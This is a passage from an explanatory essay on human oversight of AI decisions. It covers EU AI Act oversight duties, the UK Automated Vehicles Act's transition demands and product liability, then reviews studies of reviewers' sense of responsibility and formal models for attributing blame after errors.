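A confidence score could help with several of these, but a provider may be able to satisfy them without one. The Act comes closest to a review request in *Recital 73*, which describes it as essential, "as appropriate", for systems to include mechanisms that help overseers decide "if, when and how to intervene". A recital explains a law and can guide its interpretation, but doesn't impose a duty on its own.

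Deferral doesn't automatically satisfy Article 14. The duty to make oversight possible covers the system's whole operation, but a reviewer in a deferral system sees only flagged cases. An AI could send every doubtful scan to an excellent radiologist, and still nobody would be able to notice if it started making confident mistakes on the others. Someone also has to audit the unflagged cases and be able to reverse wrong decisions.

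For one kind of system, the Act requires human review however confident the AI is. When software identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, the deployer can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Police, migration, border and asylum authorities are exempt where EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate, although a false match in their work could do some of the most harm.

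The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk, and generally keep its automatic logs for at least six months. The article doesn't mention giving reviewers enough time or a manageable number of requests, but a regulator could reasonably include both under "support".

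The Act doesn't require flags, but it can make an existing flag compulsory. Providers may choose oversight measures for deployers to carry out, and must describe them in the instructions. If those instructions require an office to send every claim scored below 0.90 to an officer, lowering the threshold to clear a backlog could breach Article 26. The office can decide how to staff the reviews, but it would have to find enough officers or use the AI less.

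Providers must also disclose the accuracy that deployers can expect and any known circumstances that affect it, according to the European Commission's *Article 13*. This duty doesn't clearly cover the error rate on unflagged cases. A provider could report that its AI is right on 93.3% of scans overall, as in the thousand-scan example, and the hospital would not know whether the AI had made 27 errors or 60 on the unflagged scans. The hospital should ask for its contract to include the error rate on unflagged scans.

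### A duty that nobody can measure yet

The rule on automation bias is particularly hard to apply. In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the Act puts too much of the burden on providers and doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. A provider can warn officers about over-reliance in a training video, but the deployer sets the daily targets that make them rush. The duty is to enable people to *remain aware* of the bias, but an officer may be aware of it and still approve everything.

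Regulators also lack an agreed measure of success. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is still hard to define when oversight is "effective", or when someone understands a system well enough. An inspector could confirm within a minute that a stop button exists, but checking that officers would press it at the right time takes an experiment, such as planting known errors among the flagged claims.

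The EU postponed these duties partly because of the missing standards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit assessment. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, including medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, just before most of the high-risk duties were originally due to begin. The Commission must also issue guidelines on applying both articles.

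Older systems have even longer to comply, and some may never have to. A high-risk system in use before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A benefits office that installs its AI in 2027 could therefore have more than two further years, while a private lender with an equally old system might have no deadline. Article 22 of the GDPR covers both in the meantime.

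### The request that ends a driver's immunity

British law on self-driving cars ties criminal liability to a request much more precisely. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a car can have an authorised feature that drives it for part of a journey while a person, the *user-in-charge*, stays in a position to take control. The car can issue a *transition demand* for that person to take over by the end of a *transition period*.

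The process works as follows:

1. While the feature is driving, the user-in-charge commits no offence arising from the way the car drives. The company behind the car, its *authorised self-driving entity*, has general responsibility for keeping it safe and legal.
2. The car issues a transition demand in a form that anyone who might legally be its user can perceive, including people with disabilities.
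3. The transition period must be long enough for the user to prepare to take control and then take it. The Act sets no number of seconds. The car must go on driving safely and legally, and the user keeps their immunity.
4. The car gives another alert when the period ends. From then on, the user is liable as a driver even if they haven't touched the wheel.
5. If they still don't take over, the car must deal with the situation safely.

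An example with an invented period of ten seconds shows where the lines fall.

| Time after the demand | Event | The user's position |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | The car is still driving itself and hits a cyclist | Immune, because the period hasn't ended |
| 9 seconds | The user has just taken over, and the car runs a red light because it had been approaching too fast to stop | Immune if they drove as well as a careful and competent driver could have |
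| 14 seconds | The user is still reading a book, and the car causes a crash | Not immune, unless the crash results from the car failing to handle the missed takeover as its authorisation requires |

Under Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), the law applies to a user who has lost immunity as it would to a driver who behaved as they did, but it doesn't attribute the car's behaviour to them if they didn't bring it about. The prosecution would presumably focus on what the user did or failed to do, such as reading while the car signalled for help.

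The rules on proof make the car's records important. A defendant who claims immunity must prove that they were the user-in-charge and that the transition period hadn't ended. If they claim that the car mishandled the missed takeover, they need only produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove the claim beyond reasonable doubt. This difference makes sense because someone who wasn't driving can hardly prove a fault in the car's software.

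The user also keeps some duties throughout. The immunity doesn't cover unpaid tolls or a car the user has chosen to leave badly parked. It doesn't protect someone who tampers with the car so that it drives itself where it shouldn't, either. Using a car in an obviously dangerous state is a separate offence. PACTS (2024) lists roadworthiness, maintenance and taking over when told to among the user's responsibilities.

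The Act avoids the worst features of a moral crumple zone. Responsibility passes to the person only after a clear request and a period to respond, and the car has to be safe even if nobody answers. But a person can still take control without understanding what is happening, as the pilots of Flight 447 did. How well the Act guards against this will depend largely on how much time regulators decide a person needs to "prepare".

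None of this protects a driver yet. In June 2026, the official text still marked all of Part 1, which covers authorisation and transition demands, as not in force. Without an authorised car there can be no user-in-charge, so the immunity in Part 2 can't apply to anyone. The government also can't authorise any cars until a statement of safety principles has passed through Parliament. It has said it aims to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

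### Whether a warning protects the producer

A criminal immunity doesn't determine who compensates an injured person. In the EU, the Product Liability Directive 2024/2853 makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, expressly including software, even if they weren't at fault. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. Earlier products remain under the 1985 directive, and it is disputed whether software counts as a product under that directive.

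Under the new directive, the injured person must generally prove that the product was defective, that they suffered harm, and that the defect caused the harm. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. Courts must consider the product's instructions and warnings and how people can reasonably be expected to use it. A recital adds that a warning can't by itself make an otherwise defective product safe.

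An on-screen warning telling doctors to check every result won't necessarily protect the manufacturer of an AI scan reader from liability. If the manufacturer knows that hurried doctors accept the AI's guess, that is a foreseeable use of the product. But a system that reliably flags doubtful scans and passes them to someone who can read them may be as safe as patients are entitled to expect, even when its own guess is wrong. Conversely, a scan reader that gives a confident answer to an unreadable image might be defective because it didn't flag the image for human review.

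A reviewer's mistake doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes to another person who is injured. If a defect in the AI and a doctor's carelessness together cause a missed tumour, the patient can claim full compensation from the manufacturer, who may then try to recover part of it from the hospital under national law. An injured person who was at fault, such as a driver who ignored a clear demand to take over and was hurt in the crash, could receive less, or nothing.

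Once Article 14 applies, breaching it could also make a claim easier to prove. The directive lets a court presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Courts would have to decide whether a given failure of human oversight counts as such a breach.

The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and some damage to property and data. It doesn't cover a wrongly refused benefit or loan, because the loss is purely financial. Those claimants have to rely on an appeal, data protection law or national rules on fault. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

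### Whether oversight rules legitimise bad systems

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, makes the best-known case against this whole approach. He surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. These policies rely on people to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes.
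2. The evidence suggests that people mostly can't do this well.
3. So the policies don't protect the public from bad algorithms.
4. They nevertheless make it easier for agencies to adopt such algorithms, by giving the impression that someone is in control.
5. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was overseeing it.

Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and give evidence that its plan for human oversight works. The public could then examine that case and approve or reject it before the agency went ahead.

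The experiments in which people approved dangerous commands and unsafe requests from agents give the second premise considerable support. But Hemmer's team showed that a person and an AI can do better together than either alone when software divides the work between them. The evidence is a stronger reason to distrust untested oversight than to give up on oversight.

Defenders of oversight rules largely accept that people are unreliable but argue that the law can plan for this. Johann Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, suggests borrowing from democratic institutions, which assume that officials may be incompetent or self-interested. For example, overseers should have to justify their decisions and serve limited terms. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer needs enough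 power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, self-control and fitting intentions. A regulator could check a workplace for at least the first two.

A defender can also point to the text of the AI Act, under which human oversight is meant particularly for risks that persist after a system has met the Act's other requirements, including those on accuracy. A provider therefore can't lawfully use a human reviewer to excuse a system that fails those requirements. Rules about human involvement can also give people rights they can enforce. The Uber drivers won partly because a court could examine the company's claim that a person had made the decision.

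These replies answer the third premise better than the fourth. An agency can still announce that "a human makes the final decision" years before any court examines how that human works, and most people wrongly refused a benefit will never bring a case. Green's proposal seems right on this point and is compatible with keeping the oversight rules. Before launching the system, an office could run the kind of test described earlier, instead of waiting for a complaint.

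The Automated Vehicles Act comes closest to meeting his objection, because it requires a safe outcome when the person doesn't respond. Few offices plan for a reviewer not responding. If a flagged claim waits three weeks because no officer has time to read it, the claimant may have no money for rent. A benefits office could copy the Act by making provisional payments on claims not reviewed by a deadline, and recovering the money later only where that wouldn't cause hardship.

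## How reviewers see their own agency and responsibility

A driver can become liable at a moment fixed by law without feeling in charge of the car. Feeling in charge may affect how carefully people work. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian, 2022) reviews research on automation and cites evidence that people pay less attention to events they don't feel they control. A benefits officer who doesn't feel that a flagged claim is theirs to decide might miss a mistake that they have the time and authority to correct.

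### Ratings and time estimates

Psychologists can measure the sense of agency directly by asking people how much control they felt. But the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Sense of Agency* points out that "Did you do that?" is a strange question when nobody else could have done it. Some psychologists therefore use an indirect measure called *temporal binding*, which is people's tendency to perceive their own action and its effect as closer together than they really were. Someone who presses a key and hears a tone 800 milliseconds later might estimate the gap at 700, and the missing 100 milliseconds are treated as a sign of agency. Psychologists disagree about this interpretation because the gap can also seem shorter when one event causes another without anyone intending it.

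People's ratings of their own agency often fall as automation increases. Pagliari and colleagues describe a 2012 flight-simulator experiment in which participants rated how much they had caused an avoidance manoeuvre. The more the autopilot did, the lower their ratings were. But automation can make people feel more in control. In a difficult game where a dot responded to commands after a delay, players felt more control when the computer blocked their wrong commands than when it carried out every command. Presumably they cared more about getting the dot to the right place than about having every command carried out.

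### A partner that might act

*Working with an Online Artificial Partner* (Le, Burke and Bayliss, 2026) used both measures. Participants lost points as a circle grew on a screen, and they could stop it by pressing a key. In some rounds they had a partner called Bobby, a smiling avatar that could also stop the circle. Bobby was a simple program, set to act in 30% of those rounds and only once the circle was large. The second experiment added rounds in which Bobby could only watch.

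| | First experiment (123 people) | Second experiment (102 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Felt control out of 100, alone | 68.7 | 71.6 |
| Felt control, Bobby watching | not tested | 69.7 |
| Felt control, Bobby able to act | 63.5 | 62.0 |
| Estimated gap as a share of the real one, alone | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Estimated gap, Bobby watching | not tested | 0.87 |
| Estimated gap, Bobby able to act | 0.91 | 0.84 |

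Le and colleagues analysed only the rounds in which the participant stopped the circle. In these rounds, people felt less control over their own action when Bobby could have acted instead. When Bobby could only watch, their ratings of control did not differ significantly from those they gave when alone.

The time estimates moved the other way. The gap seemed shorter when Bobby could act, which would normally indicate a stronger sense of agency. But the evidence is weak. Le and colleagues call it "anecdotal" in the first experiment, and in the second, the estimates were not significantly shorter when Bobby could act than when Bobby watched.

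Other studies had different results. In *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*, the gap between action and tone did not seem shorter when people had a computer partner, even when they knew they had caused the tone. In *Modulations of one's sense of agency during human–machine interactions*, which had 28 participants, time estimates indicated a much weaker sense of agency when the partner was a plain motor. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* found that the measure matched the sense of agency in pairs of people but not when a person was paired with a computer. Ratings are more consistent. In *The sense of agency when working with human and robotic partners*, people reported less control with any partner, whether human, robotic avatar or computer. Ratings look like the better guide for studying reviewers.

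In the Bobby experiments, Le and colleagues asked people about control and measured their time estimates. They did not ask about responsibility or measure brain activity, but Dolan (2026), in the press article *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows*, wrote that people felt less responsible while their "unconscious brain activity" tracked their own actions more closely.

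How far this applies to review requests may depend on what the AI does after asking. If it hands over a claim and takes no further part, it resembles Bobby watching, so the officer may feel fully in control. If it keeps looking for the answer while its question is pending, it could settle the matter at any moment, as Bobby could. This is a guess, because Bobby never handed anything over.

### Six options or one

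The drone experiment tested what happens when software narrows the reviewer's choices from six actions to four, two or one. In each of its ten 40-second videos, the alert sounded after 30 seconds and the display highlighted the relevant readings, such as a low battery. When the video ended, the six actions appeared, including flying higher and landing immediately. Participants had seven seconds to choose one that a simulated AI had not greyed out, or to reject them all.

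In the first nine situations, exactly one action saved the drone, and the AI never greyed it out, so participants with one option only had to click on it. Faas and colleagues report that this group was more accurate than each of the others and decided faster. The groups with two, four and six options did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, so the restrictions clearly improved accuracy only when they left a single option.

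After the tenth situation, in which a crash was unavoidable, participants rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 to 7. People with one option felt less responsible than the rest and less able to foresee or understand the crash.

No choice could have prevented the crash, so people with several options must have felt more responsible either because they seemed to have a choice or because they had succeeded earlier. A manager could therefore make reviewers feel responsible by offering them two bad options instead of one. This makes a reviewer's feeling of responsibility poor evidence that they had any control.

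Participants in all four groups held the software's developer about equally responsible. The paper is inconsistent about how responsible they held the AI. Its abstract reports no change between groups, but its results include a significant difference between the groups with one and six options. Faas and colleagues also infer that participants treated the AI as a moral agent, but the questionnaire doesn't establish this. Someone who agrees that "the system was responsible for the crash" may mean only that it caused the crash, just as they might call a faulty brake responsible.

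These results may not apply directly to professionals. The participants were laypeople watching a simulation, and no real drone was at risk. The AI's restrictions were also perfectly reliable until the last situation. A professional who had seen similar software fail might feel more responsible for checking it, even with only one option on the screen.

The feeling of having no choice also grew during the session. *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same experiment, reports questionnaires that participants completed after the first, fifth, ninth and tenth situations. After the first, people with one option rated their autonomy 0.2 to 0.5 points lower on a seven-point scale than people in the other groups. By the fifth, the difference was 0.7 to 1.0 points. People with one option also came to find the task less meaningful than the others did. The session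 typically took 40 minutes, whereas a reviewer might do such work for years.

Among people who had a choice, each extra point of felt autonomy was associated with about 5 percentage points more accuracy. Making good decisions may have made participants feel autonomous, rather than the reverse, because they learned after each choice whether they had saved the drone.

### More responsibility beside a machine

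All the drone participants worked with an AI, whereas *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) compared AI partners with human ones. In four studies with 1,801 people in total, participants read about a bank employee who worked with either a human colleague or an AI system. The pair had made a mistake in processing loans, and the text didn't say which of them was at fault. Participants divided responsibility between the two on a slider from 0 to 100.

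| Mistake | Employee | Share with a human partner | Share with an AI partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination (study 1) | The participant | 40.8 | 47.8 |
| False financial information (study 2) | Someone else | 51.4 | 64.6 or 65.6 |
| Filing error (study 2) | Someone else | 53.8 | 65.0 |
| Irresponsible lending (study 3) | The participant | 48.5 | 58.9 |
| Discrimination (study 4) | Someone else | 55.1 | 64.1 |
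| Discrimination (study 4) | The participant | 45.3 | 55.6 |

Participants assigned the employee between 7 and about 14 points more responsibility when the partner was an AI (the paper gives two different figures for the false financial information). They did so even when they were judging themselves and had an obvious reason to blame the software. In the first study, however, people with an AI partner gave themselves slightly less than half of the responsibility.

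Nyilasy and colleagues think this happens because people see an AI as less free to choose than a human colleague. In their second study, perceived autonomy statistically accounted for about 44% of the extra responsibility. But participants rated autonomy after they had assigned responsibility, so they may have chosen ratings that justified their earlier answer. The researchers also tested whether participants took on more responsibility because the AI threatened their self-worth or because they believed it had less of a mind than a colleague, and found that neither explained the effect.

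The researchers didn't preregister these studies, meaning they didn't publicly commit to their hypotheses and analyses beforehand. All four used imagined cases at a bank. Another problem is that the slider offered only two parties. A participant who thinks software can't be responsible for anything has to move the slider towards the employee, even if they would rather blame the bank's managers or the vendor. The slider also can't record Kiener's view that several people may each be fully answerable. Nyilasy and colleagues say that people should have split responsibility equally, since the text gave no reason to blame either side. That would be true of two colleagues, but it is debatable when one party may not be capable of responsibility.

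### How both findings can hold

The bank studies seem to contradict the other experiments, in which working with a machine made people feel less in control or less responsible. But the researchers made different comparisons.

| Experiment | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues | An artificial partner that can act, against no partner | Less felt control |
| Faas and colleagues | One option, against two or more | Less felt responsibility |
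| Nyilasy and colleagues | An AI partner, against a human partner | More responsibility for the person |

People may feel less control when sharing a task with an AI than when working alone, yet still take more responsibility than they would with a colleague. The last two results both fit the idea that people assign responsibility to whoever seems free to choose. In the bank, the AI seemed less free than the employee, while in the drone experiment, the person with only one option lacked freedom. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that their effect might reverse if procedures constrained the human.

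If this explanation is right, an officer who can request records and overrule the AI will feel more responsible for a flagged claim than if they had shared it with a colleague, while one who has only an "approve" button will feel less responsible. Researchers could test this by varying both the partner (AI or colleague) and the number of options in one experiment.

Reviewers may also misjudge how much responsibility others will assign them. In the fourth bank study, people gave 64 points of responsibility to an employee called Jo who worked with an AI, but gave themselves 56 in the same position. An officer with only an "approve" button might feel even less responsible, while an outsider who knew only that a person and an AI had handled the claim together would assign the officer most of the responsibility.

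### Telling doctors who is responsible

An organisation can also tell its reviewers how much responsibility they carry. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) tested the effect of this in a randomised trial with 105 licensed physicians, and analysed the 96 who passed attention checks. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases adapted from China's medical licensing exam, rated their confidence, and then saw ChatGPT's diagnosis and reasoning. If the two diagnoses differed, the physician could change theirs.

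One group read that physicians bore full responsibility, and another read that physicians and the AI's developers shared it equally. A third group, which Liu and Wu call *dynamic*, saw reminders about responsibility when the physician and the AI disagreed. The control group had none of these arrangements.

| Arrangement | Final accuracy | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.2% | 0.150 |
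| Full responsibility | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Reminders at disagreement | 71.7% | 0.040 |

Compared with the control group, reminders given at points of disagreement raised accuracy by 12.5 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 4 to 21. They also brought confidence closer to accuracy. Telling reviewers that they were fully responsible made no significant difference to either, so it may not make them more careful. Equal responsibility made confidence match accuracy significantly less well. Accuracy was also lower, but that difference could have been due to chance.

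The gap of 0.040 most likely compares each physician's average confidence with their average accuracy. For the average gap on individual cases to be that small, physicians would have had to be almost certain of their correct diagnoses and almost certain that their incorrect ones were wrong. A physician could do well on a comparison of averages without knowing which of their diagnoses were wrong.

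Liu and Wu suspect that equal responsibility led physicians to leave some of the thinking to the AI, but they did not measure how responsible physicians felt. Their closest measure was how much credit physicians took for the diagnoses. Physicians took less credit when they had equal responsibility with the AI, and also when they got reminders on cases where they and the AI disagreed. The first group was the least accurate and the second was the most accurate, so physicians can evidently share credit with an AI whether they are using it well or badly.

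The trial is promising but small, with 24 physicians in each group, and it involved no real patients or liability. The reminders might also lose their effect over time, as approval fatigue would suggest. They depended on disagreement between the physician and the AI, not on the AI's uncertainty, so they have the same limits as Kempt and Nagel's proposal for second opinions.

### Explanations and responsibility

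Pagliari and colleagues propose that explaining an AI's decisions could restore people's sense of agency, but explanations may also have a less welcome effect. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), asked 200 people to classify prices with an AI's advice and showed some of them which features had influenced each recommendation.

In one study, explanations had the direct effect of making people less likely to give up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. But they also increased people's trust in the AI's competence and led them to attribute more responsibility to it, and both were associated with more of these mistakes. Explanations had no comparable effects on whether people accepted correct advice that would have improved their answer.

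Matschak and colleagues randomised the explanations, but not people's trust or their views about responsibility, so the experiment can't establish that holding the AI responsible caused anyone to follow it. People who had already decided to follow the AI might have been more willing to call it responsible. The possibility that holding the AI responsible leads people to follow it still matters for flagged cases, where the AI's guess is often wrong. An officer who reads a convincing explanation of a wrong guess may accept the guess partly because the decision no longer feels like their own.

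### The effect of the flag itself

None of these studies varies the uncertainty flag and measures how responsible the reviewer then feels. In the drone experiment, the alert sounded for everyone. Bobby never asked for help, and the reminders in the medical trial appeared regardless of the AI's confidence. *The Clinician's Veto* comes closest because its survey compared an uncertain AI with a confident one, but its respondents rated responsibility in a case they had read about, not for a decision they had just made.

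A reviewer who approves a doubtful claim after an AI flags it may feel more responsible because they knew it needed care, or less responsible because even the software couldn't resolve it. To find out which, researchers could give reviewers identical cases, with the same options and time to decide, and flag half of the cases at random. After a mistake, they could ask reviewers separately how much control they felt, whether they deserved blame, and whether they should have to explain the decision, because a single question about "responsibility" would not show which of these the flag had changed.

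## Working out who is responsible after a mistake

A reviewer's feeling of responsibility is poor evidence of who was responsible, so after a mistake someone has to establish what happened and what would have happened under a different arrangement.

Suppose a hospital using the system in the thousand-scan example learns that a scan it reported as normal showed a tumour. It could ask, in this order:

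1. Did the AI decide the scan alone, or did a reviewer decide it?
2. If the AI decided it, would a reviewer have got it right?
3. If a reviewer decided it, would a competent reviewer with adequate time have got it right?
4. If so, did this reviewer have enough time, the relevant facts and the authority to act on them?
5. Who set those conditions, and what did they know at the time?

Two formal methods help with parts of working out who is responsible. One sorts errors by whether human review would have prevented them, and the other measures how much a person contributed to a decision.

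### Comparing a policy with its alternative

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, begin with the whole policy. They call a policy blameworthy to the extent that it makes a bad outcome more likely than a reference policy would:

$$\delta(a,a') = \max\{0,\; P(\text{error}\mid a) - P(\text{error}\mid a')\}$$

Here $a$ is the policy in use, such as deferral, and $a'$ is the reference, such as having a person decide every case. A policy that makes errors less likely scores zero. This measure is narrower than the usual notion of blameworthiness because it leaves out what anyone knew or could control.

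In the thousand-scan example, deferral led to 52 errors and the reviewer alone would have made 97, so the hospital's score is zero. But the rule of disagreement, under which a second doctor decides whenever the first doctor and the AI disagree, would have led to about 31 errors. Compared with that rule, the hospital's score is 0.021. An investigator can't use the formula to determine which alternative the hospital should have used, and that may be the main question in the case.

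Qi and colleagues also allow a discount for policies that cost less, but they don't say how large it should be. Since the rule of disagreement needs about 1,140 readings instead of 100, the hospital could claim a large discount. That seems fair if the savings pay for other patients' care, but much less so otherwise.

### Sorting the errors

Qi and colleagues classify individual errors by whether a person working without the AI would have made the same mistake. They call an error *inevitable* if so and *avoidable* if not, and they divide inevitable errors by whether the AI flagged the case.

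| Type of error | Whom they hold responsible | Number in their pneumonia test |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidable | The AI and whoever designed the flagging mechanism | 73 |
| Inevitable, unflagged | The AI and whoever designed the flagging mechanism | 83 |
| Inevitable, flagged | The person who decided the case | 2 |

(The paper's conclusion says that it is the avoidable errors that divide into flagged and unflagged, but its definitions and results follow the scheme above.)

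The test used chest X-rays labelled "pneumonia" or "normal". A simple neural network decided a case when its estimated probability of pneumonia was high or low enough, and passed the rest to the "human", which was a second, stronger network called ResNet-18. The F1 score was 0.896 for the stronger network alone and fell to 0.831 with deferral. F1 combines the share of pneumonia diagnoses that were right with the share of pneumonia cases that the system found. Qi and colleagues treat the drop of 0.065 as the blameworthiness of using deferral, although their definition calls for the probability of error, which F1 doesn't measure.

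Under the paper's rules, the AI and its designers were responsible for 156 of the 158 errors. In most of these, the AI's confidence was too high to trigger a request for human review.

The researchers used a network as the "human", so they could find out what its answer would have been for every image. A hospital can't do that with a doctor, but it could include the missed scan in an ordinary batch and give it to several reviewers who don't know the outcome. If six out of ten spotted the tumour, review would probably have prevented the error, but nobody could be sure that the doctor on duty would have been one of the six. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to operating programming agents, makes the general point that counterfactual reasoning can test a claim about responsibility without proving it.

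"Inevitable" is also too strong. Here it means only that this reviewer would have made the same mistake, even though a specialist or a second scan might have prevented it.

Qi and colleagues suggest that better calibration and flagging could reduce responsibility for the 83 inevitable errors that the AI didn't flag. But if the AI had flagged all 83, the stronger network would still have got them wrong. The errors assigned to the "human" would have risen from 2 to 85, and no more patients would have been diagnosed correctly. An organisation that used this scheme to score its suppliers would reward them for passing on cases its reviewers couldn't solve.

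### The thousand scans again

Under this scheme, the reviewer is responsible for the 25 errors on flagged scans, while the system and its designers are responsible for the 27 on unflagged ones. Suppose that 15 of the 27 were avoidable. The reviewer would then have got the other 12 wrong too. (If the AI and the reviewer made their errors independently, only about 2 would coincide, so this assumes that some scans are hard for both.)

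How the 27 errors are divided affects what the hospital should change, but not who is responsible. Flagging more scans could prevent at most 15 of the errors. To prevent the other 12, the hospital would need a better reviewer, a second reader or another kind of test.

An investigator also has to separate the "designers" by their duties, and the AI's confidence score helps with this. Suppose scans that scored below 0.90 went to the reviewer. If the AI gave its wrong answer a score of 0.91, a slightly higher threshold would have sent the scan to the reviewer, so the hospital should explain why it chose 0.90. If the score was 0.99, almost any workable threshold would have let the error through, so the developer should explain why the AI was so confident and whether the developer had told the hospital that such errors occurred.

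### When a reviewer gets a flagged case wrong

The rule for flagged errors is the weakest part of the scheme. The reviewer decided those 25 scans and should be able to explain the decisions. But the scheme holds the reviewer responsible because they would have made the same mistake without the AI. That doesn't show they did anything wrong, since we would expect the same mistake if the scan was too unclear for anyone to read.

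A fairer test is what a competent reviewer with enough time would have done. The hospital could give the scan to ten of the reviewer's colleagues, again without telling them the outcome.

| Colleagues who find the tumour | Time the reviewer had | What to investigate next |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 3 minutes | How the reviewer read the scan |
| 9 of 10 | 30 seconds | Why the hospital allowed so little time |
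| 2 of 10 | Either | Whether the hospital should have offered another test |

In the first row, the reviewer may still have an excuse, such as a misleading message or a fault in the display. In the last row, the reviewer's answer was wrong, but most competent colleagues would have given the same answer, so there is little reason to blame the reviewer.

The investigator should also check what the reviewer's job was. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a checker that wasn't assigned a particular check shouldn't inherit responsibility for an error just because it could have caught it. The guide's example is a programming agent whose planning component relies on an outdated interface, the set of commands one program uses to communicate with another. The investigator should look first at the planner if it had access to the current version and no later check was responsible for confirming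 the version. If an index gave the planner old documentation, the error may have begun there. Similarly, an officer asked only to decide whether a claimant had a good reason to resign isn't automatically responsible for missing a mistake in the wage calculation.

The scheme also has no proper place for a reviewer whom the AI misled. In the wildlife experiment, a wrong guess from the AI made people less accurate than they were without it. The scheme counts such an error as flagged but avoidable, because a person working alone wouldn't have made it. The rule then assigns it to "the AI that made the decision", although a person made the decision. An investigator should put these errors in their own category and ask who chose to show the reviewer the guess.

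### Whether to name the AI as a responsible party

Qi and colleagues hold the AI responsible alongside its designers even when a flag would have changed nothing. They argue that responsibility should depend on the standard a trustworthy AI ought to meet, and that such an AI would always consider whether asking for human help could reduce the risk of a bad outcome.

This is a reasonable standard for judging a system's design, but it doesn't make the AI responsible in every sense. The AI can be causally responsible, since its answer led to the error. However, it can't pay compensation, and Sparrow's argument about punishment gives a reason to doubt that it can deserve blame. It might produce an explanation, but a patient who wants someone to justify the decision will still need a person or an organisation.

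Naming the AI separately could also leave part of the responsibility with nobody. If an investigator assigned half of the responsibility to the AI and half to the developer, and the developer paid only half of the compensation, the patient would not receive the other half. Kiener would avoid this by making each contributor answerable for the whole harm. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, treats the AI system and the organisation that deploys it as a single party, which also prevents the problem.

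An investigation is probably most useful when it names the AI in describing the causes and names people or organisations in assigning duties, blame or costs. For example, "The AI gave a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.99" describes what happened. The next step is to find out who could have prevented the error and whether they should have.

### Measuring a person's contribution

In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) ask how much of a decision comes from the person and how much from the software. They separate role responsibility, the duties a person has, from causal responsibility, the person's influence on the results. A reviewer may have a duty to decide every flagged case but have little influence on the results.

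For software that sorts cases into two kinds and a person who makes the final decision, their measure is

$$\text{Resp} = \frac{H(X\mid Y)}{H(X)} = \frac{H(X,Y)-H(Y)}{H(X)}$$

$X$ is the person's decision and $Y$ is the software's output. $H$ is *entropy*, a measure of unpredictability. It is 0 if the result is always the same and 1 if there are two equally likely results. $H(X\mid Y)$ is how unpredictable the person's decision still is to someone who knows the software's output. The measure is therefore 0 if the output completely determines the person's decision, and 1 if the two are unrelated. (Two of the later papers mistakenly subtract $H(X)$ instead of $H(Y)$.)

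Suppose a benefits office shows its officers the AI's guess on every flagged claim, and half of the guesses are "eligible". An officer who follows each kind of guess 90% of the time has a causal responsibility of 0.47. This falls to 0.19 for an officer who follows them 97% of the time, and to zero for one who always follows them.

Douer and Meyer calculated the responsibility measure for a perfectly rational person who knew how good the software was. Such a person relies on the software more as it improves. In their main example, responsibility falls below 20% once the software is more than twice as good as the person at telling the two kinds of case apart. Keeping a person "in the loop" therefore doesn't ensure that they contribute much.

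The score measures a person's influence on the decision, not the quality of their judgement. An officer who ignored the AI and tossed a coin would score 1. An officer who read every file thoroughly but happened to reach the AI's answer each time would score 0, because Douer and Meyer count only a person's *unique* contribution. A low score is a good reason to check whether an officer is approving claims without reading them, but it doesn't prove that they are.

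The measure also divides responsibility only between the person and the software. It doesn't show how much of the software's share belongs to the developer, the manager who chose the threshold or anyone else.

### An alarm that is almost always right

Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, applied the measure to a cheese factory in Israel. The factory has 30 milk containers, each with a sensor that alerts the control room when the container is empty. The operator then presses a button to flush the container with detergent. About once a month, a sensor fails and triggers an alert while the container still holds milk. There are about 144 true alerts a day, so 99.975% of alerts are correct.

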